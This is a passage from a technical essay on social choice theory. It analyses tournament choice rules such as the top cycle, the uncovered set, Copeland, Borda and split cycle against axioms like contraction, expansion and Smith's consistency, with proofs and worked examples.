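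Brandt and Harrenstein answer that one can often redescribe the options. The guest then chooses between whole outcomes, each made up of the piece taken and the pieces left behind. The outcome "the middle piece, leaving a larger one" is no longer available once the largest piece has gone, so contraction doesn't apply. This reply works for the cake example but helps less with cycles. When c drops out of {a, c, d}, the proposals a and d needn't have changed in any way the voters care about.

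A better reply for cycles explains why the rule accepted a in the first place. On {a, c, d}, d beats a, but c beats d and a beats c. If losing to an available option were enough to disqualify a, it would disqualify all three. The rule therefore accepts a despite its loss to d, because a beats c, which beats d. When c is removed, that reason no longer applies, and d's win over a becomes decisive. The intuitive defence wrongly assumes that an option that gives a sufficient reason to reject x on a small menu must also do so on a larger one.

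On this view, C(M) contains the options that are acceptable on the menu M, and their acceptability need not carry over to other menus. The main question is whether one option's win over another rules out the loser whatever else is available. If it does, nothing can be chosen from a cycle of three, because each option loses to another. Keeping contraction requires accepting the loser on some pair, such as a when only a and d are available. Giving up contraction also has a drawback, because whoever draws up the menu gains influence. If a would lose to d, a supporter of a can make it acceptable by adding c to the menu.

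Brandt and Harrenstein also suggest keeping a version of contraction that applies to the chosen set as a whole. If a rule chooses the set X from a menu, it should choose exactly X from any smaller menu that contains all of X. This condition concerns only the removal of unchosen options, so the change from {a, c, d} to {a, d} doesn't violate it. Together with Condorcet consistency, it forces the rule to choose all three options in a cycle of three. If the rule chose only a, it would have to choose a from {a, d}, where d wins. If it chose only a and c, it would have to choose both from {a, c}, where a wins. The other cases fail in the same way.

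The top cycle satisfies this set version of contraction, but the uncovered set does not. In the ten-option tournament built earlier, removing the five unchosen copies also eliminates b and e from the uncovered set.

### Letting the preference depend on the menu

If a single preference relation cannot explain the choices, a separate relation for each menu might. Without further restrictions, this explanation would be empty because it would fit any choice function. One could always say that on each menu the chooser prefers every chosen option to every unchosen one.

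Under *local rationalizability*, each menu has an acyclic relation, and the rule chooses the options that have nothing ranked strictly above them. If x ranks strictly above y in one menu, it must still do so when other options are removed, but not necessarily when options are added.

The uncovered set works like this, with covering as the strict preference. On {a, b, c}, option a covers b and c, and b covers c. If we add d, which beats a and b but loses to c, then c can reach both a and b in two wins, through d. So a and b no longer cover c, and the only covering relation left is that a covers b.

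A choice function is locally rationalizable exactly when it satisfies expansion. To prove that local rationalizability implies expansion, suppose the function chooses x from A and from B but not from A ∪ B. Then some y in A ∪ B is strictly preferred to x on that menu. If y is in A, the preference also holds on the smaller menu A, which contradicts the choice of x from A. The same argument applies if y is in B.

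For the converse, assume expansion and construct the relations from the choices. On a menu A, place x above y if the rule never chooses y from any menu within A that contains both x and y. These relations have the three required properties:

- *Preferences survive removal.* If B is part of A, every menu within B is also within A. So if x is above y on A, it is above y on B whenever B contains both.
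- *There are no cycles.* Suppose x₁ is above x₂, x₂ is above x₃, and so on until the last option is above x₁. Consider the menu made up of just these options. For each of them, the menu contains another that prevents the rule from choosing it, so the rule would choose nothing.
- *The rule chooses exactly the unbeaten options.* If the rule chooses y from A, then A itself is a menu from which it chooses y in the presence of every other option, so nothing on A is above y. If nothing on A is above y, then for each other option x there is a menu within A that contains x and y and from which the rule chooses y. Together these menus make up A, so by repeated use of expansion the rule chooses y from A.

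The equivalence has had several discoverers. Tyson proved it in the 2005 working paper and published it in 2008, and it appears again in Duggan (2019), in *Weak rationalizability and Arrovian impossibility theorems for responsive social choice*. Brandt and Dong, who had also found it independently, trace the core of the argument to a 1985 article by Aizerman. They show too that the two other classical theorems have counterparts without contraction:

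| Type of relation maximised | Same relation for every menu | Relation may vary, but strict preferences survive removal |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic | Contraction and expansion | Expansion |
| Quasi-transitive | Contraction, expansion and Aizerman | Expansion and Aizerman |
| Transitive | Contraction and strong expansion | Strong expansion |

In each row, allowing the relation to vary removes contraction and leaves the rest unchanged.

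The meaning of the varying relation depends on the application. Tyson (2007), in *Cognitive Constraints, Contraction Consistency, and the Satisficing Criterion*, interprets it as limited perception, where a person notices fewer of their own preferences as the choice becomes more complex. In one example from the working paper, four options have values 0, 1, 2 and 3. When all four are available, the person notices only that the worst is inferior and accepts the other three. When the worst is removed, the person notices that the best is superior and accepts only that one.

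This account is plausible for a shopper facing a long shelf, but it doesn't fit a vote count, which is just as clear with five options as with two. Brandt and Dong's explanation suits voting better. In it, a rule breaks cycles by ignoring some of the wins on them. The top cycle ignores every win that lies on any cycle, and in a tournament the uncovered set ignores every win that lies on a cycle of three. Adding options can create new cycles but leaves the old ones in place, so a win ignored on a small menu is also ignored on a larger one.

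The restriction on preferences isn't always reasonable. Tyson mentions Sen's example of a visitor who would rather have tea with an acquaintance than go home, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or heroin. The visitor learns something about the host from the larger menu, and prefers going home to having tea only when heroin is also offered. Local rationalizability excludes such cases, so expansion is a doubtful requirement where the menu itself carries information.

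### Which rules satisfy which conditions

The uncovered set satisfies expansion and the Aizerman condition, because covering is transitive and one option still covers another when other options are removed. It violates strong expansion in the running example. The rule chooses b from {b, c}, because b beats c, and it chooses a, c and d from {a, b, c, d}. Since it chooses c from the larger menu, strong expansion would require it to choose b there too, but a covers b. The rule that excludes only Pareto-dominated options also violates strong expansion on these two menus, since it accepts both b and c from the pair.

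*Split cycle*, a newer voting rule, uses the size of each majority and discards the narrowest win or wins in every cycle. Dong proves that it satisfies expansion but not the Aizerman condition. Suppose x beats y by three votes, y beats z by three, and z beats x by one. Split cycle discards z's win and chooses x alone. If y, which was not chosen, is removed from the menu, there is no longer a cycle, so the rule chooses z.

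Two well-known scoring methods fail all four conditions. One is *Copeland's rule*, which chooses the options with the most wins. It chooses all three options from {a, c, d} and all three from {b, c, d}, because each set is a cycle in which every option has one win. From the union {a, b, c, d} it chooses only a and d, which have two wins each. This violates expansion, because c is chosen from both smaller sets but not from their union. Removing the unchosen b from the union adds c to the choice, which violates Aizerman.

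*Borda's rule* gives an option one point for each available option that a voter ranks below it. From {a, b, c, d} it chooses a, with six points to d's five, but from {a, d} it chooses d. This breaks both contraction and the Aizerman condition. The rule also breaks expansion, because it chooses d from {a, d} and, tied with b and c, from {b, c, d}, but not from all four. Borda's rule is not Condorcet consistent, so a rule that gives up Condorcet consistency can still violate contraction.

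The table covers tournaments that come from voters' strict rankings. No rule in it satisfies both Condorcet consistency and contraction, as the theorem requires.

| Rule | Condorcet consistency | Contraction | Expansion | Aizerman | Strong expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncovered set | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Split cycle | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
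| Copeland's rule | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise the whole menu | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borda's rule | No | No | No | No | No |
| Everything not Pareto-dominated | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

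## Excluding the bottom layer and the top cycle

Contraction and the expansion conditions compare choices from different menus. Other axioms apply to a single menu and specify which of its options a rule must choose or reject. These are easier to judge because checking them takes only one record of wins. Two of them are Smith's consistency and Condorcet transitivity, and the top cycle is the only rule that satisfies both.

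### From undominated options to bottom layers

The mildest axiom requires a rule to choose every maximal option. An option is maximal if nothing on the menu beats it, and it is hard to see why a rule should reject such an option. In a tournament only a Condorcet winner is maximal, so the axiom requires a rule to include the Condorcet winner when there is one. The axiom never requires a rule to reject anything, so the rule that always chooses the whole menu satisfies it.

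Condorcet consistency adds that the Condorcet winner must be the only choice. Borda's rule fails this requirement on {a, b, d}, where d is the Condorcet winner because it beats both other options. Options a and d receive four points each, so the rule chooses both.

Neither axiom restricts the choice from the full menu of the running example, which has no Condorcet winner, so a rule could satisfy both and still choose e. A third axiom excludes e by requiring that a rule never choose an option that loses to all the others on a menu of two or more. Condorcet consistency does not imply this axiom. For example, the rule that chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, and the whole menu otherwise, is Condorcet consistent but chooses e. The third axiom does not imply Condorcet consistency either, because Borda's rule satisfies only the third axiom. It does so because an option that loses every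 majority comparison gets fewer than half the votes in each pair, and therefore less than half the maximum score. The average score is exactly half the maximum, so some other option must score higher.

The third axiom can stop excluding an option when a worse one is added. Suppose all three voters rank a sixth option, f, below e. Then e no longer loses to everything, so the axiom allows a rule to choose it. But e still loses to a, b, c and d, and adding f doesn't make e a better choice. Smith's consistency requires a rule to reject both e and f, because every option in {a, b, c, d} beats every option in {e, f}.

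Applying the third axiom repeatedly would remove f and then e, but it cannot remove options at the bottom that form a cycle. If a, b, c and d all beat three further options that beat each other in a circle, none of the three loses to every other option, so the axiom removes none of them. Smith's consistency excludes all three at once. It also implies each of the earlier axioms, because a Condorcet winner is a one-member upper part and an option that loses to all the others is a one-member lower part.

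The defence of cyclic choices in the previous section also supports Smith's consistency. Under that defence, an option is acceptable despite a loss if a chain of wins leads from it back to the option that beat it. No such chain leads from a bottom layer to the upper part, so the defence does not cover options in the bottom layer.

A procedural argument also supports Smith's consistency. An option outside the top cycle can't win a series of pairwise votes, and Moulin, following McKelvey and Niemi, extends this to any system of pairwise votes in which every option enters one or more times. An option from the upper part wins whenever it meets one from the lower part, so the final winner must come from the upper part. A committee that decides by successive pairwise votes therefore satisfies Smith's consistency, whatever its agenda.

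These arguments assume that the dominance relation contains all the relevant information, which someone who favours Borda's rule would deny. On {a, b, d}, Smith's consistency excludes a because d beats it by two votes to one, but voter 1 ranks d last among the three and nobody ranks a last. If such facts about rankings matter, a bottom layer may contain an option worth keeping.

### Condorcet transitivity

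Condorcet transitivity requires a rule to choose every option that beats a chosen option. Moulin gives an equivalent form, that every chosen option beats every unchosen one, so the chosen options form a dominating set.

The axiom has some appeal as a principle of fairness between options. If the committee accepts c and rejects b, b's supporters can object that b beat c. Under Condorcet transitivity, supporters of a rejected option never have this complaint, because that option lost to every accepted one.

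The complaint is weaker than it sounds. The case for accepting c is that it beats d, and b does not beat d. Option a covers b, so b's win over c gives the committee no reason to prefer b to a. The uncovered set therefore chooses c without b. Copeland's rule departs even further from the axiom, because it chooses only a and d from the full menu although c beats d. Both rules satisfy Smith's consistency.

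In a tournament, Condorcet transitivity implies the mildest axiom, because a Condorcet winner beats any other option a rule might choose. The rule need not choose the winner alone, however. On {a, b, c}, where a beats b and c, and b beats c, Condorcet transitivity allows {a}, {a, b} and the whole menu. It also allows a rule to choose an option that loses to all the others, if the rule chooses all the others too.

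The following table shows how many non-empty choices each axiom allows on three menus. The first menu has a Condorcet winner, the second is the running example, and the third adds f.

| Axiom | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c, d, e} | {a, b, c, d, e, f} |
|---|---|---|---|
| No axiom | 7 | 31 | 63 |
| Choose every maximal option | 4 | 31 | 63 |
| Choose a Condorcet winner alone | 1 | 31 | 63 |
| Reject an option that loses to all others | 3 | 15 | 31 |
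| Smith's consistency | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Condorcet transitivity | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Smith's consistency and Condorcet transitivity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding f doubles the number of choices allowed by the axiom about losers, because e becomes available again. Smith's consistency still allows 15 choices. Condorcet transitivity allows one choice for each layer of the tournament, because a dominating set consists of the top one or more layers.

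### Why the two axioms leave only the top cycle

The top cycle is the largest rule satisfying Smith's consistency. The proof, which Moulin calls straightforward and omits, has two steps. First, the top cycle satisfies the axiom. If a menu splits into an upper and a lower part, no option in the lower part can reach the upper part, so none of the lower options is in the top cycle. Second, no rule that satisfies the axiom can choose an option outside the top cycle. The top cycle is a dominating set, so the options outside it form a bottom layer, which the rule must reject.

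The top cycle is also the smallest rule satisfying Condorcet transitivity. To prove this, take any rule that satisfies the axiom, let y be an option it chooses, and let x be any member of the top cycle. A chain of wins leads from x to y. The option just before y on the chain beats y, so the rule must choose it. The same argument applies to each earlier option in turn, back to x. The rule therefore chooses the whole top cycle. The top cycle satisfies the axiom because an option that beats one of its members can reach every other option through that member.

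Therefore, only the top cycle satisfies both axioms. We can also show this using dominating sets. Condorcet transitivity requires the choice to be a dominating set, and Smith's consistency requires it to lie inside every dominating set, so it must be the smallest dominating set, which is the top cycle.

This argument doesn't use neutrality or independence, and it doesn't compare choices from different menus. It also works without the general preference for small or large rules that each theorem would require on its own.

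### Strong expansion leads to the same rule

Condorcet transitivity also follows from strong expansion, a condition that connects menus, if the rule chooses the winner alone from every pair. Suppose b beats c and the rule chooses c from {a, b, c, d}. Its choice from this menu then includes something from {b, c}, so by strong expansion it must include everything chosen from {b, c}, which is b. The same reasoning applies to any chosen option and anything that beats it, so the rule satisfies Condorcet transitivity on every menu and therefore contains the top cycle.

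The top cycle itself satisfies strong expansion. Suppose a smaller menu contains some member z of the larger menu's top cycle, and x belongs to the smaller menu's top cycle. Then x reaches z, and z reaches everything on the larger menu, so x does too. The top cycle is therefore the smallest rule that satisfies strong expansion among those that choose the winner from each pair.

Bordes found this characterisation in 1976 while looking for a way around Arrow's theorem, by taking the choices from pairs as given and asking how a rational chooser should extend them to larger menus. Brandt and Dong simplify the result by using preferences that may vary with the menu. The preferences on each menu must be transitive, and the winner of a pair must remain at least as good as the loser when other options are added. A chain of wins from x to y therefore makes x at least as good as y. A member of the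 top cycle has such a chain to every other option, so nothing can rank strictly above it, and the rule must choose it.

Moulin states a related theorem with more axioms: neutrality, independence, Condorcet consistency, expansion and a condition that Moulin names after Sen. The last two combine into a property that Moulin also calls strong expansion, although it is weaker than Bordes's. It requires everything chosen from either of two menus to be chosen from their union, but only when the menus have a chosen option in common. A rule could satisfy this property while choosing only c from the cycle {a, c, d}, because the three pairs have different winners and so no two pairs share a chosen option. Bordes's condition would require the rule to choose a as well, since a beats c.

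Moulin therefore needs neutrality and independence, which force a rule to choose all three options from a cycle of three. The weaker property is then sufficient. In the running example, the rule chooses every option from both {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}. Both choices include c and d, so the rule must choose all four options from the union, including b. Bordes's condition makes neutrality and independence unnecessary, but it is a stronger assumption.

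All these theorems set only a lower bound on what a rule chooses. For example, the rule that chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one, and the whole menu otherwise, satisfies strong expansion but still chooses e. The top cycle is the only rule that satisfies both strong expansion and Smith's consistency. Smith's consistency also requires a rule to choose the winner from each pair, so no separate assumption about pairs is necessary.

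The weaker axiom about losers would not be enough here. One rule chooses a Condorcet winner alone if there is one, and otherwise rejects only an option that loses to all the others. This rule satisfies strong expansion and agrees with the top cycle throughout the running example, but once f joins the menu, it also chooses e, which the top cycle excludes.

Brandt and Lederer arrive at the top cycle from a different starting point, the requirement that voters should never gain by misreporting their preferences.

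### Breaking the cycles in every possible way

If cycles prevent a menu from having a best option, one can delete wins until no cycle remains and then choose whatever is undominated. Different deletions lead to different choices, so Duggan pools the choices from every minimal deletion. A deletion is minimal if restoring any one of the deleted wins would bring back a cycle. In a tournament, the pooled choices are exactly the top cycle, but the result is more complicated when ties are allowed.

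The running example has five such deletions.

| Deleted wins | Ranking that remains | Undominated option |
|---|---|---|
| c over d | d, a, b, c, e | d |
| d over a, d over b | a, b, c, d, e | a |
| d over a, b over c | a, c, d, b, e | a |
| a over c, b over c | c, d, a, b, e | c |
| a over b, a over c, d over b | b, c, d, a, e | b |

Each of a, b, c and d comes first at least once, and e never does. In a tournament, every such deletion leaves a complete ranking. If a deletion removed x's win over y, restoring that win would complete a cycle, so the remaining wins contain a chain from y to x. Any two options are therefore connected by a chain, and in only one direction because no cycles remain. Only the top option in the ranking is undominated.

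To prove the general result, take any member x of the top cycle. For every other option y, find a shortest chain of wins from x to y and keep its last win. Each kept win is by an option closer to x than the one it beats, so the kept wins form a tree that has a chain from x to every other option and contains no cycle. Then go through the remaining wins one at a time, adding each unless it would complete a cycle. The wins left out form one of the permitted deletions. Every win over x is left out, because it would complete a cycle with the tree's chain from x to the winner. So x is undominated after this deletion and belongs to the pool.

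For b in the running example, the tree consists of b's wins over c and e, c's win over d, and d's win over a. Adding the wins of a, c and d over e creates no cycle. Adding a's win over b, a's win over c or d's win over b would create one, so these three wins are the deletions in the last row of the table.

Nothing outside the top cycle enters the pool. If y is outside, some member t of the top cycle beats y, and y cannot reach t, so t's win over y is not part of any cycle. A permitted deletion never removes such a win, because restoring it could not bring back a cycle. So t still beats y after every permitted deletion, and y is never undominated.

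The same argument relates this method to the description of the top cycle as the rule that ignores every win on a cycle. A win appears in some permitted deletion exactly when it lies on a cycle. Both methods select a, b, c and d. Deleting all of these wins at once leaves the four options undominated together, while deleting as few as necessary and pooling the results finds them one at a time.

Trees of wins also show how much of the record one needs to justify a choice. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025), in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, look for the smallest sets of results that guarantee an option's place among the winners, however the other comparisons turn out. For the top cycle, they prove that every such set is a tree rooted at the option, with n − 1 wins on a menu of n options. In the example, four of the ten results are thus enough to show that b belongs to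 the top cycle. With 100 options, 99 of the 4,950 results are enough.

Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, prove a matching result for excluded options when some comparisons are missing. An option is certain to fall outside the top cycle, however the missing comparisons are filled in, exactly when there is a non-empty set of other options whose members are all known to beat every option outside the set. In the example, the wins of a, b, c and d over e are enough to exclude e, even if nobody has compared the first four options with each other.

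One direction is immediate, because such a set is dominating whatever the missing results turn out to be. For the other direction, we can treat every missing result as a possible win for either side and look at which options can be reached from the given option by a chain of known or possible wins. If some options cannot be reached, they all have known wins over every option that can, so they form a set of the required kind. If every option can be reached, a tree of known and possible wins leads from the given option to all the others. The tree uses each pair at most once, so the missing results can all be filled in to agree with it, and the option then belongs to the top cycle.

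### When the top cycle contains everything

Moulin considers the top cycle too large. In the family of tournaments described earlier, option n's upset of option 1 puts every option in the top cycle. If the committee votes on the options one after another and n enters last, against option 1, that one win makes n the winner.

Large top cycles arise in practical problems too. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* studies groups that assign one house to each person and compare complete assignments by majority vote, where ties are possible. With five or more people, the top cycle always contains one, two, all, all but one or all but two of the assignments. Five people and five houses give 120 assignments, so a top cycle with more than two contains at least 118 and does little to help anyone choose between them.

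Duggan's result suggests a reply. The top cycle excludes an option only if no way of breaking the cycles, without deleting more comparisons than necessary, would put that option first. If it excludes nothing, every option comes first in some ranking produced this way. The rule may then be unhelpful, but the need to remove cycles does not by itself justify rejecting any option. Doing so requires a reason to prefer some deletions to others.

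This reply is correct, but it relies on a loose standard for deleting no more than necessary. In the running example, putting d first takes one deletion, c's win over d, while putting b first takes three, including a's win over b, on which all the voters agree. Both sets of deletions meet the standard, because restoring any single deleted win would bring back a cycle, and the method treats them equally. In Moulin's family with 100 options, deleting the one upset leaves option 1 first, but putting option 3 first requires at least 99 deletions.

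Slater's rule instead allows only the deletions that remove the fewest wins, and in the running example it chooses d alone. Moulin finds looking for the closest ranking much more appealing than counting each option's wins, and notes that the options at the top of the closest rankings always belong to the uncovered set. Where vote counts are available, one could also prefer to delete narrow wins, as split cycle does. The reply is therefore convincing only to someone who has no basis for comparing deletions, and the record of wins by itself provides one.

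Contet and colleagues point out that every member of the top cycle needs the same number of results to establish its membership, so this number cannot separate strong members from weak ones. The length of the chains can separate them, and the uncovered set uses it to exclude b.

The complaint that the top cycle is too large also affects the two axioms differently. Smith's consistency allows a rule to choose b but doesn't require it, so someone with this complaint can keep the axiom and choose a finer rule. Condorcet transitivity does require b, as does strong expansion for any rule that chooses the winner from each pair. Rejecting b means giving up both of these and explaining to b's supporters why c, which lost to b, remains acceptable. Someone who uses the uncovered set can explain that a covers b, while nothing covers c.

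## Expansion from triples and the uncovered set

Covering gives a reason to reject b, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that covering matters. Moulin's main theorem, mentioned earlier as a lower bound, shows that any rule satisfying neutrality, independence, Condorcet consistency and expansion must choose every uncovered option. None of these axioms refers to covering. The proof starts with choices from pairs and triples, where the axioms are easiest to judge, and uses them to construct the choice from a large menu.

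### Moulin's theorem

Take any rule that satisfies the four axioms.

- *Pairs.* The winner of a pair is its Condorcet winner, so the rule chooses it alone.
- *Cycles of three.* Neutrality and independence require the rule to choose all three options, by the renaming argument given earlier.
- *Larger menus.* Let x be an uncovered option on a menu M, and consider each other option y in turn. If x beats y, the rule chooses x from {x, y}. If y beats x, then by the two-step principle x beats some z that beats y. These three options form a cycle, so the rule chooses x from {x, y, z}. Each y therefore belongs to a pair or triple from which the rule chooses x, and together these small menus make up M. By repeated use of expansion, the rule chooses x from M.

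In the running example, option c beats d and e but loses to a and b. Since c beats d and d beats a, a, c and d form a cycle, and the rule chooses c from {a, c, d}. Since d also beats b, the rule chooses c from {b, c, d} for the same reason. It chooses c from {c, e} because c beats e. These three menus contain all five options, so the rule must choose c from the full menu.

The table lists a suitable pair or triple for each option against each rival.

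| Option | Against a | Against b | Against c | Against d | Against e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | {a, b} | {a, c} | {a, c, d} | {a, e} |
| b | none | – | {b, c} | {b, c, d} | {b, e} |
| c | {a, c, d} | {b, c, d} | – | {c, d} | {c, e} |
| d | {a, d} | {b, d} | {a, c, d} | – | {d, e} |
| e | none | none | none | none | – |

The rows for a, c and d are complete, so every rule that satisfies the axioms chooses these three. The proof doesn't apply to b, because b beats only c and e, and neither beats a.

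The uncovered set satisfies all four axioms. Its definition treats options alike and refers only to wins on the menu, and earlier sections showed that it satisfies Condorcet consistency and expansion. It is therefore the *least permissive* rule that satisfies all four.

The proof needs Condorcet consistency on pairs, while Moulin states it only for the full set of options. Here, unlike in the proof about contraction, the other axioms imply it for pairs. Suppose the rule chose the loser from some pair, either alone or together with the winner. By neutrality and independence, it would then choose the loser from every pair. Now consider a tournament without cycles, which is a ranking. The lowest option loses every comparison, so the rule would choose it from every pair that contains it and, by expansion, from the full set. But the full set has a Condorcet winner, which the rule must choose alone.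 The rule therefore chooses only the winner from each pair.

Later authors often list fewer axioms because they include some of them in the definition of a rule. Brandt (2008), in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, does this with both neutrality and independence. He also notes that the renaming argument applies beyond cycles of three, to any menu where, for every two options, some renaming takes one to the other and preserves all the wins. A rule must choose every option from such a menu, for example from five options in a circle, each of which beats the next two. These larger menus don't force a rule to choose covered options, because the uncovered set satisfies the axioms and never chooses a covered option.

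### Using one win many times

The argument for c uses the same win twice, since c beats only d on both {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}. Someone who favours Copeland's rule could accept c on each triple and still object to choosing it from the full menu, where c loses to two options while a and d lose to only one each.

Under expansion, losses cannot add up in this way. If neither c's loss to a nor its loss to b is a reason to reject c while d is available, then the two losses together are not a reason either. This is reasonable if each loss is to be answered separately, because d is still on the menu to answer both. It is less reasonable if we treat the number of losses as evidence of how good an option is.

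In a tournament with 100 options from Moulin's family, option 100 beats option 1 and loses to the other 98. But it forms a cycle of three with option 1 and each of the options from 2 to 99, so any rule that satisfies the four axioms must choose it. All 98 cycles depend on its one win over option 1. This is a serious objection to expansion in a sports league, where that win might have been luck. The objection is weaker when the comparisons come from a complete count of votes, because a majority did prefer option 100 to option 1.

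The theorem also limits how much a rule can exclude when there are many options. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) proves that in a wide range of large random tournaments, the uncovered set is very likely to contain every option. When it does, any other rule that satisfies Moulin's axioms must also choose every option.

### Why the theorem needs all four axioms

Dropping any one of the axioms makes the theorem false. Each of the first four rules below violates one axiom, satisfies the other three and leaves out at least one uncovered option.

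| Rule | Axiom violated | Choice from the full menu |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered set of the reversed tournament | Condorcet consistency | {e} |
| Two-stage rule with the priority order b, c, d, a, e | Neutrality | {b} |
| Copeland's rule | Expansion | {a, d} |
| Split cycle, with each win weighted by the winner's total wins | Independence | {d} |
| Uncovered set | None | {a, c, d} |

The first rule reverses every win and then finds the uncovered set. It satisfies neutrality, independence and expansion because the uncovered set does, but it chooses the loser from every pair. When the wins in the example are reversed, e beats every other alternative, so the rule chooses only e.

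The second rule comes from Horan and Sprumont (2021), in *Two-Stage Majoritarian Choice*. It uses a fixed priority order over the options. The first stage removes every option that loses to an available option with higher priority. The second stage chooses the remaining option that beats all the others that remain. There is always exactly one such option, the survivor with the lowest priority, because losing to any other survivor would have eliminated it in the first stage.

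With the order b, c, d, a, e, option b survives the first stage because only a and d beat it, and both have lower priority. Every other option loses to one with higher priority (c to b, d to c, a to d, and e to all four), so only b is left. Without neutrality, a rule can therefore satisfy the other three axioms and choose only an option that every voter ranks below a.

This rule satisfies independence because, apart from the fixed order, it uses only comparisons between options on the menu. It is Condorcet consistent because a Condorcet winner survives the first stage and beats every other survivor. For expansion, suppose the rule chooses x from both A and B. No higher-priority option in either menu beats x, so x survives the first stage on A ∪ B. Any other option that survives this stage also survives on whichever of A and B contains it, so x beats it. The rule therefore chooses x from A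 ∪ B.

Horan and Sprumont designed the rule for decisions that need a single outcome, such as passing a law. They suggest that the priority order could favour cheaper policies, follow the order in which members proposed them, or match the chair's preferences. Neutrality and independence require a rule to choose all three options from a cycle of three, so a rule that always chooses a single option violates at least one of these axioms. Using the priority order to select one member of the uncovered set would also violate expansion. In one of Horan and Sprumont's examples, this method chooses option 2 from {1, 2, 3, 4} and from {2, 5}, but option 1 from all five, because adding option 5 makes option 1 uncovered.

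Copeland's rule violates expansion because, as shown earlier, it chooses c from {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} but not from their union.

An example for independence must use comparisons with options outside the menu and still satisfy expansion. One can build such a rule from split cycle, which discards the smallest win or wins in every cycle. The new rule measures the size of a win by the number of options the winner beats in the whole tournament, rather than by the majority. In the running example, every win by a or d has size 3, and every win by b or c has size 2. On {a, c, d}, the rule discards the smallest win, c's win over d, and chooses d alone.

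Suppose c had beaten b. Then a, c and d would have three wins each, and all the wins in the cycle {a, c, d} would have the same size. The rule would discard all three wins in the cycle and choose every option. The comparisons among a, c and d haven't changed, so the rule violates independence.

The rule still satisfies the other axioms. It is neutral because relabelling the options moves their win counts with them. A Condorcet winner lies on no cycle, so all its wins remain and the rule chooses it alone. For expansion, suppose the rule chooses x from A and from B. If some y still beat x on A ∪ B after the discarding, y's win would also remain on whichever of A and B contains y, since every cycle in that menu is also in A ∪ B. The rule would then not have chosen x from that menu.

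### Replacing neutrality and independence

Neutrality and independence are needed only for cycles of three, and other axioms can replace them. Brandt and Dong characterise the uncovered set as the finest rule that chooses the winner from each pair and satisfies expansion, the Aizerman condition and a limited form of *idempotency*. This last condition requires that when a rule chooses exactly two options, applying it again to those two returns both. In a tournament one of the two beats the other and would be chosen alone, so the condition prevents the rule from ever choosing exactly two options.

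On {a, c, d}, these conditions require the rule to choose all three options. If it chose only a, then by the Aizerman condition, removing c could not add anything to the choice. But removing c makes d the only choice, because d beats a. The same argument rules out choosing only c or only d. Since the rule can't choose exactly two options either, it must choose all three. The rest of Moulin's proof then applies.

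This version is useful when there is a good reason to treat options differently, such as when one is the status quo. The ban on choosing exactly two options also has some appeal of its own. Peris and Subiza (1999), in *Condorcet choice correspondences for weak tournaments*, argue that if only two options are left and one beats the other, it is natural to choose the winner alone. They use a similar condition to extend Moulin's theorem to comparisons with ties.

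### A lower bound leaves covered options available

Moulin's theorem doesn't give a reason to reject b or e. The top cycle satisfies all four axioms and chooses b. The largest Condorcet-consistent rule chooses the whole menu when there is no Condorcet winner. It also satisfies the axioms, so it is the most permissive rule that does. From the full menu of the example, it chooses all five options.

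To check that this rule satisfies expansion, suppose it chooses x from A and from B. If A ∪ B has no Condorcet winner, the rule chooses everything there, including x. If A ∪ B has a Condorcet winner w, then w belongs to A or B and is the Condorcet winner on that menu too. The rule chose x from that menu, so x must be w.

Of the four axioms, only Condorcet consistency directly excludes options, and it does so only when there is a Condorcet winner. Adding Smith's consistency excludes e, because the rule can then choose nothing outside the top cycle. The rule must still choose everything in the uncovered set, so on the full menu it can choose either {a, c, d} or {a, b, c, d}. Excluding b requires an axiom under which an option's rejection from small menus can lead to its rejection from a large one.

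### An upper bound from pairs and triples

By expansion, a rule chooses x from a menu M if, for every other option y in M, it chooses x from some pair or triple within M that contains both x and y. The converse, called the *triple condition* below, is that a rule chooses x from M only if there is such a pair or triple for every y.

The triple condition is much weaker than contraction because it requires only one suitable small menu for each rival. A rule that chooses a from {a, c, d} need not also choose a from {a, d}, since {a, c, d} can itself be the supporting menu.

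If a rule also excludes bottom layers from pairs and triples, it chooses only the winner from a pair and only the Condorcet winner from a triple that has one. The uncovered set is the largest rule that meets these requirements.

To prove this, suppose such a rule chooses x from M, and let y be any other option in M. By the triple condition, the rule chooses x from some pair or triple within M that contains y. If this is the pair {x, y}, then x beats y. If it is a triple {x, y, z} with a Condorcet winner, that winner must be x, so x again beats y. Otherwise x, y and z form a cycle, and either x beats y, or x beats z and z beats y. In every case x reaches y in at most two wins, so x is uncovered.

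The uncovered set also meets the requirements. If an uncovered option x beats y, then x is also uncovered in the pair {x, y}. Otherwise, x beats some z that beats y, and x is uncovered in the cycle {x, y, z}. The uncovered set excludes bottom layers because it lies inside the top cycle.

Option b fails the triple condition against a. Four menus of at most three options contain both.

| Menu | Condorcet winner |
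|---|---|
| {a, b} | a |
| {a, b, c} | a |
| {a, b, d} | d |
| {a, b, e} | a |

None of them allows the rule to choose b, so the rule must reject b from the full menu. Option e fails against every rival because it loses to all of them.

This result allows a rule to leave out some uncovered options. Copeland's rule satisfies the triple condition, because it chooses only uncovered options and agrees with the uncovered set on pairs and triples. It leaves out c even though c passes the test against every rival.

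To require c as well, we have to add expansion, neutrality and independence. Moulin's theorem then implies that the rule chooses every uncovered option, and the triple condition excludes all others. The uncovered set is therefore the only rule that satisfies neutrality, independence, expansion, the triple condition and the exclusion of bottom layers from pairs and triples. Because these axioms determine both which options must be chosen and which can't be, the result doesn't depend on a general preference for rules that choose few or many options.

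### A published form of the triple condition

Dutta and Laslier (1999) state an equivalent condition in *Comparison functions and choice correspondences*. If a rule chooses x from a menu of at least four options, that menu must be the union of smaller menus from each of which the rule also chooses x. They call this condition "contraction", but it is much weaker than the contraction axiom used here.

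Dutta and Laslier's condition implies the triple condition because it can be applied again to any smaller menu that still has four or more options, until every menu has at most three. Each rival y then lies on one of these menus together with x. Conversely, if the triple condition holds on a menu of at least four options, the pairs and triples that support x are smaller menus of the kind their condition requires.

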